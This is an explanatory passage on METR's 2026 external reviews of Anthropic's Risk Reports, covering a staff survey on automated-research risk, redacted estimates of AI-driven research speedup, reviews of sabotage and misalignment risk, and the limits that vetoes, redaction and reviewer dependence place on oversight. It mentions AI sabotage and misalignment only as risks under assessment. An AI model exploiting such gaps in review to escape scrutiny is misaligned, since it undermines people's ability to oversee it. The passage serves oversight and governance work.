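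Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without an answer. METR also noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

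Another objection concerned the threat model. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the AI model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously without full automation, if AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In the executive summary it published in May, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

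The review had a modest effect on the report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey, and removed one significant and one minor objection from an updated version of its review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument about full automation. METR had also recommended indicators that would show acceleration earlier, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's August report discussed leading indicators, though the company may have planned this anyway.

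In a similar earlier review, METR (2026) assessed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to make the public version consistent with the second.

### What redaction hides

Some parts of a threat model should stay secret because a public account of which steps stop people from making a biological weapon, and how a model might help, could be useful to an attacker. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to redact material for legal reasons and to protect privacy and trade secrets. The company must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason.

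In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

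In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Confidential review can partly make up for redaction, because a reviewer who has seen the evidence can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. How far this helps depends on the terms. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026 had different ones:

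| Subject and date of review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | Survey questions, an internal review and answers to METR's questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Automated research, November, with a wider assessment | The private report, internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for the wider assessment |

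*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. A company's veto over a review is a problem even if unused, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften criticism in advance, and readers would never learn of a blocked review.

The November terms were better in this respect, but METR still had to publish its conclusions without most of the supporting details. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial interest, but it is also a safety argument if faster progress is itself the danger. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it and, according to Brinsa, noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

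That makes the reviewer's independence important. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A reviewer that depends on continued access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. This reduces leaks, but few of those researchers' colleagues can then check their work.

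Anthropic's policy sensibly requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. But the policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders can decide whether a model has crossed that threshold. The November announcement left it unclear whether the requirement now applies, because Anthropic based the announcement on expected future models and did not consider that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. The Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

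Reviews also take time. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, almost four months later. At the pace METR measured that month, AI time horizons double in slightly less time than that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check a threat model while staff were still using it to make decisions. If evaluators from different organisations recorded their conclusions before comparing them, readers would have a better idea of how much a finding depended on one team's judgement.
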